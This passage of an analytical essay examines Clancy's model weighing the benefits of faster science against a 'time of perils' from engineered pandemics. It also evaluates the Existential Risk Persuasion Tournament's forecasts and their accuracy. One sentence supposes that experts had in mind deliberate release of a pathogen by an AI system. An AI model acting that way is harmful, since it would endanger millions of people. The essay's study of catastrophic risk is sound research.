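
| Change | Onset | End | Length in years | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 15 | Year 55 | 40 | 3.9% |
| Science permanently 10% faster | Year 13.6 | Year 50 | 36.4 | 3.6% |
| Science leaps ahead by one year now | Year 14 | Year 54 | 40 | 3.9% |
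| Science 10% faster, but something else ends the danger | Year 13.6 | Year 55 | 41.4 | 4.1% |

If a single leap comes before the onset, the whole period starts and ends earlier but lasts just as long. The last row shows a possibility Clancy raises, in which AI developed outside academic science eventually removes the threat of bioweapons. Faster academic science would then lengthen the dangerous period, because it would bring the weapons sooner but not the defences.

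### What forecasts leave out

Using the growth model for prediction would require estimates of α, β, γ, δ̄, the discount rate and the growth rate, as well as of how far real policy departs from the planner's. Economists have estimated the discount rate, the growth rate and γ in other work. Forecasts of catastrophe could help estimate δ̄, and forecasts for several dates could help estimate α, since the annual rate of catastrophe before the peak grows at α times the growth rate of technology.

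They would provide almost no information about β, because x equals 1 before the peak, so x^β equals 1 whatever β is. If β were 1.2 instead of 2, the simulated risk would be the same in every year until about 2049, but in the long run it would fall by only 0.12% a year instead of 0.4%. Forecasts for later dates would combine the effects of technology and safety with each forecaster's guess about future policy. Gan observes that nobody has measured how much AI risk a given amount of safety research removes. Forecasters could address this more directly by giving two probabilities for the same catastrophe, one with present spending on safety and one with, say, twice as much.

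## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and how far to trust it

For a long time, most estimates of existential risk came from single authors or quick polls. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 such claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They found that researchers often repeat badly made estimates even when sounder ones exist. In one case, two estimates of the chance that influenza research would cause a pandemic differed by more than seven orders of magnitude, although both came from the same simple model. Beard and colleagues recommended wider use of structured elicitation, in which many specialists answer the same precisely worded questions and revise their answers after seeing each other's reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest such exercise on existential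 risk, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022.

### Who took part and what they did

The tournament had 169 participants. According to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, 89 were superforecasters, who had earned that label in a 2015 study or through top results in later short-run tournaments. The other 80 were experts, whom the Institute recruited through advertisements, university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. One advertisement, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the EA Forum. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, so the expert group probably had a larger share of people already worried about extinction than their professions do.

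Only 14 of the experts specialised in biological risk. Eight were graduate students and one was a professor. Six worked on health security and one on synthetic biology. Williams warns against treating the 14 as a representative sample of the field.

Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and could revise their answers. Next, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for a second round of argument and revision. Finally, participants saw the forecasts and discussions of other teams and could update once more. There were 59 questions, many covering several dates, and Clancy reports that people typically spent dozens of hours on them.

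The Institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030. It could not do this for forecasts about 2100, so it also rewarded participants for writing persuasive explanations and for predicting other participants' forecasts, which it calls intersubjective accuracy.

The organisers handled the most extreme biological questions differently because they feared that open discussion of how a pathogen might kill more than 10% of humanity, or all of it, would spread dangerous ideas. They asked about these outcomes only in surveys before and after the tournament, without written explanations. All 14 biorisk experts answered the first survey but only seven answered the second, so the final expert median is the middle one of seven answers.

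### Two groups, two levels of risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median forecasts for all causes combined. Each annual rate in the table is the constant rate that would produce the corresponding forecast over the 78 years from the end of 2022 to the end of 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dies within five years) | 9% | 20% |
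| Equivalent annual rate | 0.12% | 0.29% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 1% | 6% |
| Equivalent annual rate | 0.013% | 0.079% |

The experts' probability of catastrophe is about twice the superforecasters', but their probability of extinction is six times as high. Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe suggests that superforecasters expect about one catastrophe in nine to end in extinction, and experts nearly one in three. These ratios are only a rough guide to what individuals think.

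Both groups also consider the present unusually dangerous. The survival record of *Homo sapiens* makes a natural extinction rate above 1 in 87,000 a year unlikely. The superforecasters' rate is about 11 times that bound, and the experts' is about 70 times. The two groups therefore disagree about how far the risk has risen above its natural level. Their all-cause forecasts for 2100 do not show when it rose or whether it will fall.

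The groups were furthest apart, in percentage points, on artificial intelligence and closest on nuclear war. Their median forecasts for extinction from engineered pathogens, 0.01% and 1%, differed by a factor of 100, and this difference matters most for Clancy's model.

Probabilities this small are hard to elicit. In a separate survey of the public, respondents who answered in odds put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than respondents who answered in percentages. An Institute employee, commenting on the announcement, expected a weaker effect among tournament participants, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most experts had already thought about the risks. That is plausible, but the public survey's effect was so large that even a much weaker one could considerably change a forecast of 0.01%.

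### Why four months of argument changed so little

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the tournament's designers hoped that experts would bring knowledge, superforecasters would bring skill at prediction, and the two groups' forecasts would converge. In most risk categories the forecasts did not converge, and few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

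Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions where they would never be embarrassed by the result. As evidence, Karger and colleagues report that participants who were strongly concerned about AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

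Several participants blamed the format. One remembered spending 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and then waiting more than a week for comments, by which time the details were no longer fresh. Another thought live calls would have worked better than comment threads. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which removed many of the people who were supposed to do the persuading.

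These are a few people's recollections, and a better format might not have closed the gap, because the two sides had similar expectations for the near future. The researchers compared the participants most and least concerned about AI and found surprisingly close agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators. Evidence can favour one view over another only if it is more probable under that view. People who agree about the next eight years but disagree about the next eighty therefore have little evidence that could persuade each other, however carefully they reason, although each might still treat an informed opponent's opinion as evidence.

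The superforecasters' and experts' median forecasts of extinction from engineered pathogens moved further apart between the two surveys. The superforecasters' median fell by an order of magnitude, while the experts' rose slightly. Half of the biorisk experts did not answer the second survey, so the rise may only reflect who dropped out.

### Clancy's case for the superforecasters

Clancy prefers the superforecasters' numbers, partly because forecasters with higher intersubjective accuracy, meaning those who better predicted other people's forecasts, expected less risk. Among superforecasters, the most accurate fifth by this measure put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the least accurate fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the corresponding figures were 1.1% and 32%. The people who best predicted others' forecasts plausibly also understood the opposing arguments best.

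Hadshar, in an account of the tournament's AI forecasts, notes that skill at predicting one's peers goes with accuracy on short-range questions, but that its value for long-range ones is unclear. The scoring may also favour typical opinions. Many people assume that others think roughly as they do, so someone with an unusually high forecast will tend to guess too high for everyone else and score badly, even if the high forecast is right. Karger and colleagues found that strong AI-risk proponents overestimated other people's forecasts. If most participants had been pessimists, the same habit would have lowered the optimists' scores. This does not fully explain the pattern, because the best-scoring experts gave forecasts well below their own group's median of 6%. However, their forecasts were close to the superforecasters' 1%, which they also had to predict.

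Clancy also argues that temperament influences the forecasts. The tournament asked about catastrophes from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, which have no obvious connection with AI. Yet the third of participants most worried about AI put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 0.14%, while the least worried third put it at 0.01%. Clancy thinks it more likely that the experts are too pessimistic than that the superforecasters are too optimistic, because pessimists may be drawn to the study of catastrophe, while he sees no reason why optimists would be drawn to forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters also get regular feedback when they are too optimistic.

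Ord's estimate of a 0.01% existential risk from all natural causes over the next century provides a rough check on the natural-risk forecasts. The optimists gave the same figure for a natural disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. Such a disaster should be much more likely than one that permanently ends humanity's prospects, so their 0.01% looks too low and 0.14% looks reasonable. Ord may be a pessimist himself, but he considers natural risks very small.

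Correlated forecasts can also have a reasonable cause. Beard and colleagues point out that a triggering event usually becomes a global catastrophe only if the damage spreads through vital systems and people fail to contain it. Anyone who thinks that food supplies and governments are fragile should therefore give higher probabilities to catastrophes from asteroids, pandemics and wars. Self-selection doesn't prove that forecasters are biased either, since people may enter the field because they have found good evidence of danger.

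Clancy also cites the experts' track record as support, but calls the evidence scant. In a study of economic development programmes, academics and superforecasters were about equally good at predicting results two to nine years ahead, but superforecasters were better at giving ranges that contained the true answer. A closer parallel is a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, for which futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chances of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. Apparently one attack occurred in that period, whereas their estimates add up to 1.23 expected attacks at the low end of their ranges, 2.75 at the midpoints and 5.4 at the high end.

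A single count is weak evidence for choosing between these figures. If attacks occur independently and the true expectation was 2.75, there was a 24% chance of seeing no more than one. Exactly one attack is only about twice as likely under an expectation of 1.23 as under 2.75. The result is stronger evidence against the high end, where the chance of one attack or none is about 3%. But superforecasters did not make competing predictions for the study, and small attacks are poor evidence about pathogens that could kill tens of millions of people.

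Experts might also know of dangers that generalists miss. Clancy accepts that they may start with this advantage but argues that debate should have removed it, since he uses forecasts made after the two groups had exchanged arguments. This is a fair reply for the question about pathogens killing more than 1% of humanity, which teams debated. It does not work for extinction from engineered pathogens, because nobody exchanged written arguments on that question, and the two groups' forecasts for it differ a hundredfold.

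The experts' other answers make it harder to tell what they had in mind. Their median forecast for bioweapon attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, lower than the superforecasters' total of about 0.19 expected attacks. Yet they gave an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, some 80 million people, by then. Williams suggests that they may have failed to connect their answers, or may have been thinking of a route that the attack questions left out, such as deliberate release by an AI system. Another possible route is an accident with an engineered pathogen. Most of the biological questions were optional, so different experts may also have answered different questions. Failing to connect the answers would be a reason to trust the experts less, while an omitted route would be a reason to trust them more.

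### How the first forecasts turned out

Clancy finished the May 2024 version of his report before the Forecasting Research Institute had scored the tournament. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The Institute's summary of the assessment, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities they had assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

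| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results depend on how fast language models improved, so together they favour the experts by much less than the roughly 65 to 1 they would if they were independent. The results bear on biological risk because Clancy expects AI to make bioweapons easier to build. Someone who underestimates the pace of AI may also date the start of the dangerous period too late.

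The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. They had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters had expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. The experts had expected faster technological change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

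Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which supports Clancy's use of group medians, but the medians still did not beat trend extrapolation.

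The Institute also compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their forecasts for 2100 and found correlations close to zero for every long-term risk. With only 38 questions, luck makes up a good part of anyone's score, so a weak relationship could exist without showing up. But the results so far give no reason to prefer one group's estimates of extinction risk on grounds of accuracy.

### What the scores can show about 2100

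The success of the simple rules is a particular problem for time-of-perils models. The Institute attributes their success partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not occur and about quantities that change slowly. An onset year is by definition a break in the trend, so a rule that assumes no change will score well in every ordinary year and miss the onset. A forecaster can earn a good record in the same way.

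Later results will help show which group forecasts better only on questions where the two disagree. Both expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so that count will not help. A more useful question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he does not, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one.

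Forecasts of extinction itself are almost impossible to score. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving to 2100 and the experts gave it 94%, so 78 years of survival would favour the superforecasters by only 1.05 to one. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Telling a forecaster who says 1% from one who says 6% with odds of 20 to one would typically take between 50 and 90 independent events of this kind, and there is only one to observe.

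A modeller therefore has to decide how to weight the two groups with little help from the scores. Even a strong preference for the superforecasters leaves the experts with a large influence on the result. If a modeller gives 90% weight to the superforecasters' 0.01% for extinction from engineered pathogens and 10% to the experts' 1%, the weighted average is 0.109%. That is nearly 11 times the superforecasters' own figure, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the experts. Clancy's reasons may justify leaning towards the superforecasters, but using their number alone would require near-certainty that the experts are wrong.

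## Clancy's model of science and engineered pandemics

In his report, first posted in 2023 and revised in May 2024, Clancy asks whether an extra year of scientific progress does more good than harm if it also brings forward a time of perils. He imagines a philanthropist who pays for efforts to make science more productive, such as randomised trials of how government agencies award research grants. These efforts succeed and people become richer and healthier, but terrorists also get the means to engineer a pandemic a year sooner.

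This was a practical question for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grantmaker where Clancy worked. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he explained that it had an innovation policy programme, despite the possible dangers, because the estimated return was very high. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen describe its approach as speeding up science while reducing the risks.

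Clancy's model treats science as a whole, although slowing only the dangerous research would be a more obvious policy. He cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that attempts to separate them would probably fail within a decade. Clancy thinks that even a few years of separation could be valuable now. His model includes only biological dangers, because universities still produce most fundamental advances in the life sciences, while AI progress comes mainly from companies. He cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who found that makers of bioweapons have mostly lacked skill rather than materials, and he expects AI to supply some of that skill.

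### A parent's choice

Clancy introduces the trade-off with a parent who can delay science by one year. On the day their child is born, a danger will begin that adds *d* to everyone's annual probability of death. An extra year of danger has a chance *d* of killing the child, and if the child dies, the grandchild is never born. If *U* is the welfare of a whole life, the extra year therefore reduces expected welfare by 2*dU*.

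The benefits of science arrive slowly, so only the grandchild enjoys them. If a year of science improves the grandchild's life by a fraction *x* through higher income and *y* through better health, it is worth about (x + y)U. The parent should delay science if *d* is above the break-even value

d* = (x + y)/2.

For *x*, Clancy values a year of healthy life at 2 units and measures the benefit of extra income by the rise in its natural logarithm. He estimates that a year of science raises later incomes by 0.25%, which adds 0.0025 units to each year, or 0.125% of its value. For *y*, he starts from a world life expectancy of 72.8 years in 2019, which had been rising by 0.338 years annually. He credits science with 56% of the rise, so a year of science lengthens life by about 0.19 years, or 0.261%. The break-even value is then 0.193% a year, well above the rates of 0.002% to 0.04% that he derives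 from the tournament.

Counting more generations raises the break-even value, d*, only if the benefits of science last. If the parent also cares about great-grandchildren, the extra year endangers three lives but science improves two, so d* rises to 2(x + y)/3, or 0.26%. As the number of generations grows without limit, d* approaches x + y, or 0.39%. If the benefits fade after a generation or two, counting more generations gives the danger more weight instead.

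### The full model

In the full model, Clancy adds up the welfare of everyone alive in every future year. One person's welfare in year *t* is

u(t) = 2 + ln(income in year t / income today).

In Clancy's model, saving one year of life today is worth as much as raising 200 people's incomes by 1% for a year. The population is multiplied by (1 + *s*) each year until the onset year *t*₁, and by (1 + *s*)(1 − *d*) each year afterwards. A pandemic that kills 10% of humanity about once a century is represented as a *d* of 0.1% a year.

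The dangers of science arrive before its benefits. An engineered virus would spread around the world within weeks or months, but Clancy estimates that science takes 20 years to produce new technology in rich countries and another 54 years to improve an average person's life. The 54-year figure is the midpoint of two estimates: average world income takes about 60 years to reach the present level of the leading scientific countries, and average life expectancy takes about 48. The total delay, *T*, is 74 years.

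| Parameter | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Population today, n(0) | 8.05 billion | Estimate for 2023 |
| Population growth, s | 0.6% a year | Compromise between present growth of 1.1% and a projected fall to below zero by 2100 |
| Population growth after a pause, s′ | 0.5967% a year | Slower fall in the death rate |
| Income growth from science and technology, G | 1% a year | Half of long-run growth in the United States |
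| Income growth in the year a pause takes effect, g | 0.75% | Share of inventions that depend on science |
| Delay before benefits, T | 74 years | Spread of income and health gains |
| Annual probability that past trends remain informative, p | 0.98 | AI, extinction and economic breaks |

The value of *g* is partly guesswork. About 24% of patents cite scientific articles directly, and Clancy assigns these inventions 30% of the value of technological progress because they are worth more than average. He assumes that a year's pause would halve progress in this 30% and reduce it by a fifth in another 50% that depends on science indirectly. The two losses, 15% and 10%, add up to a quarter of *G*.

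He then compares ordinary progress with a world that switches science off for one year. The pause delays the onset of the perils by a year. With *d* at 0.1% and an onset in 15 years, about nine million more people would be alive just after the danger begins. From year 75 onwards, however, everyone who is alive earns about 0.25% less, and the population grows slightly more slowly forever because medical progress is permanently behind. Clancy divides the difference in total welfare into four effects:

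| Effect of the year of science | Formula |
|---|---|
| Peril | −d × n(0) × Δ |
| Income | N × L′/(1 − d) × (G − g) |
| Health | N × U₇₅ × [L − L′/(1 − d)] |
| Interaction of health and income | N × G × [L² − L′²/(1 − d)] |

Here Δ is the welfare, per person alive today, that people can expect between the onset and the arrival of the benefits. *N* is the expected population in year 74, counting only futures in which past trends still hold, and U₇₅ is one person's welfare in year 75. *L* is the number of later life-years that the model expects for each person alive in year 74, including the lives of descendants:

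L = p(1 + s)(1 − d) / [1 − p(1 + s)(1 − d)].

*L′* is the same expression with *s′* in place of *s*. If *d* is zero, *L* is about 70 years and *N* is 2.8 billion. The peril effect is always negative and the income effect is always positive. The other two can have either sign, because science reduces ordinary deaths but adds a year of danger.

The value of s′ appears to be a mistake. The death rate falls by 0.0075 percentage points a year, and if science is responsible for 56% of that, a pause should reduce population growth to 0.5958%. Clancy's 0.5967% removes only 44% of the yearly improvement, the share that does not depend on science. With *d* at zero, correcting this would increase both the health effect and the interaction by about 28%, so Clancy's figure understates the value of science.

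The assumption of permanent 0.6% population growth is a larger problem, since demographers expect the population to stop growing. In a second version of the model, Clancy assumes 130 million births a year and fits survival curves to American data, with medical gains that gradually slow, so the population settles at around 13 billion. Science no longer affects how many people are born, so health losses come only from early deaths. Delaying the onset of the time of perils helps only people alive at the time, because everyone born later spends their whole life in danger either way. This version has no simple formula, so Clancy computes 3,000 years of welfare numerically. He prefers this version for estimating the value of science.

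### The epistemic regime

Both versions extend past trends centuries ahead, although Clancy doubts that those trends will last. He calls the period in which they still inform us about the future the current epistemic regime. It could end through explosive growth driven by AI, human extinction, a nuclear war or a climate disaster, or simply because nobody can foresee the effects of policy any longer. If humanity has a constant probability *p* of remaining in the regime each year, total expected welfare is

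V = Σ [pᵗ × n(t)u(t) + (1 − pᵗ) × n̂(t)û(t)],

where n̂ and û are population and individual welfare after the regime ends. Clancy assumes that pausing science changes neither *p* nor anything that happens after the regime. The second term is then the same with and without the pause, and it disappears when he subtracts one total from the other. Only differences within the regime remain, each multiplied by pᵗ. In effect, *p* is a discount factor, although Clancy gives future people's welfare the same moral weight as that of people alive today.

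The cancellation is convenient but leaves out some benefits. If a delay saves someone in year 20 and the regime ends in year 30, the model counts only ten more years of that person's life. It also stops counting the extra income from science when the regime ends, so the omission does not clearly favour either side.

Extinction needs separate treatment, because it would prevent humanity from ever reaching the next regime. If the annual probability of extinction during the perils is dₓ, and the future after the regime is worth V*, Clancy subtracts a further cost from the value of a year of science:

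dₓ × (1 − p)/[1 − p(1 − dₓ)] × V*.

For the extinction rates he uses, the middle fraction is within about 1% of 1, so the loss is practically dₓ × V*. His formula assumes the danger begins immediately. If it begins in 15 years, there is a 26% chance that the regime ends first, so the loss should be about a quarter smaller.

### How Clancy arrived at 2% a year

Clancy's *p* of 0.98 means a 2% chance each year of leaving the regime. He adds up three risks:

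- **Transformative AI, 1.6% a year.** Members of an Open Philanthropy panel gave probabilities of about 10% to 45% that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2043. The midpoint, 27.5% over 20 years, is equivalent to 1.6% a year.
- **Extinction from other causes, 0.08% a year.** Ord's total of 1 in 6, minus his 1 in 10 for AI, leaves 1 in 15. Clancy spreads this over the years to 2100.
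- **An economic break, 0.3% a year.** The economist Thomas Philippon found one major break in the trend of productivity, in the 1930s. Clancy dates the industrial revolution to 1700, which makes one break in roughly 300 years.

The second risk includes engineered pandemics, which the model already covers through *d* and dₓ, but it is too small for the double counting to matter much. AI accounts for about four-fifths of the total.

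The tournament's own forecasts imply much lower rates. Clancy calculates exit rates of 0.05% a year for superforecasters and 0.46% for experts, using the tournament's questions about extinction and about world economic growth above 15% a year. He considers these rates too low to use for discounting, because the regime could end in other ways and the questions stop at 2100. Both rates also make *p* too high for the sums in his first version, which are finite only if *p* is below 0.994 when the population grows by 0.6% a year.

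Clancy assumes a 2% chance each year that the regime ends, but he uses the tournament's lower rates when he adjusts its pandemic forecasts for that possibility. The model therefore uses inconsistent probabilities for the same event. The chance of leaving the regime by 2100 is 79% at 2% a year, compared with about 4% and 30% at the tournament's two rates.

### A check against newer forecasts

Expectations about AI have changed since Clancy made his estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the survey's panelists would agree that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

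Multiplying these answers (80% × 50%) gives a 40% chance by 2050, or about 2.1% a year. This is only a rough estimate, because the two medians may come from different people. The implied annual rate is 1.7% until 2039, about 2.6% from 2039 to 2065 and 2.0% for the rest of the century, so a constant rate is a tolerable simplification. The 2.1% corresponds to Clancy's 1.6% for AI alone. Adding his other two risks to the 2.1% would give a total of about 2.5%.

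But AGI could arrive without ending the regime. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms highly skilled professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Such a system might spread slowly because of its price, and physical work could change little. The regime could also end without AGI, for instance through a nuclear war.

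The wording creates another gap because the experts were predicting what a panel would agree on. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the same panel, thanked the Institute for correcting an error involving similar wording in an earlier question.

Another question in the 2026 survey comes closer to what Clancy means by a new regime. Experts forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale that compares it with earlier technologies. On average they gave a 35% chance to an impact like that of electricity, 24% to one like agriculture and 11% to one like the rise of humans. The trends of the past century already include electricity, so a change of that size might leave them intact. If an impact at least as large as agriculture's ends the regime, these answers imply an exit rate of about 3% a year. If only the highest level ends it, the rate is 0.8%. Clancy's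 2% is a reasonable choice within this range, which is wide because he defines the regime's end loosely.

The choice has a large effect on the balance between danger and benefit:

| Annual exit rate | Chance that the regime survives to the onset (year 15) | Chance that it survives until the benefits begin (year 75) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (tournament superforecasters) | 99% | 96% |
| 0.46% (tournament experts) | 93% | 71% |
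| 2% (Clancy) | 74% | 22% |
| 2.5% (2026 survey for AI, plus Clancy's other risks) | 68% | 15% |

A higher exit rate reduces the weight of the benefits much more than the weight of the danger, because the benefits come sixty years later. A higher rate therefore strengthens the case for a pause, which is why Clancy calls his 2% rate conservative. If the newer forecasts are right, 2% is no longer especially conservative.

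### A sudden start and no scheduled end

In step-function terms, Clancy assumes a single jump in risk at t₁ and a constant rate afterwards. The period of higher risk ends only when humanity leaves the epistemic regime. At an exit rate of 2% a year, the period lasts 50 years on average if it begins, and there is a 26% chance that humanity leaves the regime before then. The model assumes that no vaccine, treaty or surveillance system lowers *d* during the period.

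Assuming a sudden jump in the excess mortality rate affects when a delay lowers the rate, but not the total reduction. If the rate instead climbed to *d* in twenty equal yearly steps, delaying the whole climb by a year would reduce the rate by d/20 in each of twenty years. That adds up to *d*, the same as delaying a single jump by a year.

The model's assumption that the dangerous period never ends matters more. If science also ended the danger, a one-year pause would only shift the dangerous period, just as a one-year leap does. Clancy rules this out, which makes a delay look more valuable.

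Clancy places the onset of the time of perils about 15 years ahead, but he estimates that science takes about 20 years to become technology. A pause in science today could therefore delay the onset only if dangerous biology moves from the laboratory into use faster than the average discovery.

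## From forecasts to annual pandemic rates and an onset year

Nobody in the tournament forecast an onset year. Clancy derives one, along with the increase in risk, from participants' forecasts of the probability that a genetically engineered pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period, by the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100. Participants also made these forecasts for non-engineered pathogens, here called natural. The table gives each group's median forecasts after the debates.

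| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered, biorisk experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Natural, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Natural, biorisk experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

### The rate in each interval

These probabilities are cumulative, so the experts' 8% for 2050 includes their 1.22% for 2030. To isolate the years in between, Clancy divides one survival probability by another. The experts give a 98.78% chance of no engineered pandemic by 2030 and a 92% chance of none by 2050. If there has been none by 2030, the chance of getting through the next twenty years is therefore 0.92/0.9878, or 93.1%. The twentieth root of this is 0.99645, which makes the average annual rate 0.355%. For any two dates *a* and *b*, the formula is

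h = 1 − [(1 − P_b)/(1 − P_a)]^(1/(b − a)).

| Annual rate | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, superforecasters | 0.036% | 0.063% | 0.051% |
| Engineered, biorisk experts | 0.175% | 0.355% | 0.050% |
| Natural, superforecasters | 0.072% | 0.060% | 0.040% |
| Natural, biorisk experts | 0.143% | 0.206% | 0.067% |

Clancy counts seven years from 2023 to 2030, but the period from the start of 2023 to the end of 2030 is eight years. Using eight would lower the experts' first rate to 0.15% and make the later increase slightly larger.

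For engineered pandemics, both groups' rates rise after 2030 and fall after 2050, as they would in a time of perils. The experts' rate doubles and then drops by 86%. The superforecasters' rate rises by about three-quarters and then drops by less than a fifth.

If biotechnology is the source of the new danger, the rate of engineered pandemics should rise relative to the rate of natural ones, and after 2030 it does in both groups. Among superforecasters, an engineered pandemic goes from half as likely as a natural one to about equally likely. But the experts' natural rate has the same hump as their engineered rate, rising by 44% after 2030 and falling by two-thirds after 2050. Some teams gave reasons for natural risk to grow, such as climate change, changing land use and ageing populations, but none of these is likely to disappear in 2050. Perhaps the experts did not raise their answers enough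 for the longer period. If so, this could also explain part of the hump in their engineered rate.

Both groups expect natural pandemics to be much rarer than in the past. Williams reports that the teams most often put the historical rate of pandemics this deadly at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which would mean a 20% to 24% chance of one by 2100. Most forecasters gave a lower chance because of vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance. Adding the superforecasters' engineered and natural rates for 2030 to 2050, their most dangerous decades, gives about 0.12% a year, well under half the historical rate. The experts' total is 0.56%, well above the historical rate.

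### Adjusting for worlds that leave the regime

Clancy's model uses the risk of a pandemic if the world is still in the current epistemic regime. A forecaster might give a low probability because engineered pandemics seem unlikely, or because AI or extinction seems likely to come first. In Clancy's extreme example, someone is certain that a pandemic will happen every year the regime lasts, but thinks there is a 90% chance each year that the regime ends. This person would forecast a 10% chance of a pandemic in the coming year, although their forecast conditional on the regime lasting is 100%.

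Clancy combines forecasts on other questions to estimate how likely each group thought an exit was. He first removes engineered pathogens from the total risk of extinction. The experts put the total at 6% and engineered pathogens at 1%, so the risk from everything else is 1 − 0.94/0.99, or 5.1%. For superforecasters he gets 0.9%. He then adds the probability that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in at least one year by 2100, which he treats as a sign of transformative AI. The median forecast was 25% for experts and 2.75% for superforecasters. This gives a 30.1% chance of leaving the regime by 2100 for experts and 3.65% for superforecasters, which he spreads evenly over the years.

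Next, he divides each pandemic forecast by the chance that the regime still holds at that date.

| Conditional forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.52% | 4.16% |
| Biorisk experts | 1.26% | 9.06% | 14.62% |

The division is correct only if no world that leaves the regime before the forecast date has had an engineered pandemic by then. Clancy assumes this on the grounds that such pandemics cannot happen after extinction or transformative AI. But a world that leaves in 2090 has already spent 67 years at risk. The assumption also leads to inconsistent estimates for the same period. The division raises the experts' 8% chance of an engineered pandemic by 2050 to 9.06% in the 2050 forecast but to 11.4% in the 2100 forecast, because the latter divides by the smaller chance that the regime lasts until 2100.

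It is better to treat a pandemic and an exit as competing events. Suppose that pandemics occur at a constant annual rate λ and exits at a constant annual rate μ. The probability of a pandemic within *T* years and before an exit is then

λ/(λ + μ) × [1 − e^(−(λ + μ)T)].

With the experts' exit rate of 0.465% a year and 77 years to 2100, their forecast of 10.25% implies a λ of about 0.17%. The chance of a pandemic by 2100 in a world that stays in the regime is then about 12%, not 14.6%. If the pandemic rate can differ between the three intervals, the chance is 11.4%. The correction lowers the experts' rate for 2030 to 2050 only slightly, from 0.41% to 0.39%, but roughly halves their rate after 2050, from 0.13% to 0.06%. Clancy's method therefore misses much of the fall in the rate that the experts' forecasts imply. The correction is negligible for superforecasters, who thought an exit unlikely.

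The calculation also combines forecasts from different groups of experts. At most 14 biorisk specialists supplied the pandemic forecasts, AI specialists supplied the 25% for explosive growth, and experts in all fields supplied the total for extinction. Clancy acknowledges the mismatch and responds that experts' views on different catastrophic risks were strongly correlated. The correlation suggests that experts who worry about pandemics also tend to worry about AI, but it does not show that the biorisk specialists would have given explosive growth a 25% chance. If they agreed with the superforecasters' 2.75%, their conditional forecast for 2100 would be 11.1% even by Clancy's method.

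Clancy also tries a broader definition of exit that counts catastrophes killing more than 10% of humanity. This raises the chance of exit by 2100 to 11% for superforecasters and 42% for experts, and the experts' conditional forecast to 17.6%. He prefers the narrower definition because he doubts that losing a tenth of the population would permanently change humanity's course.

### Two exit rates in one model

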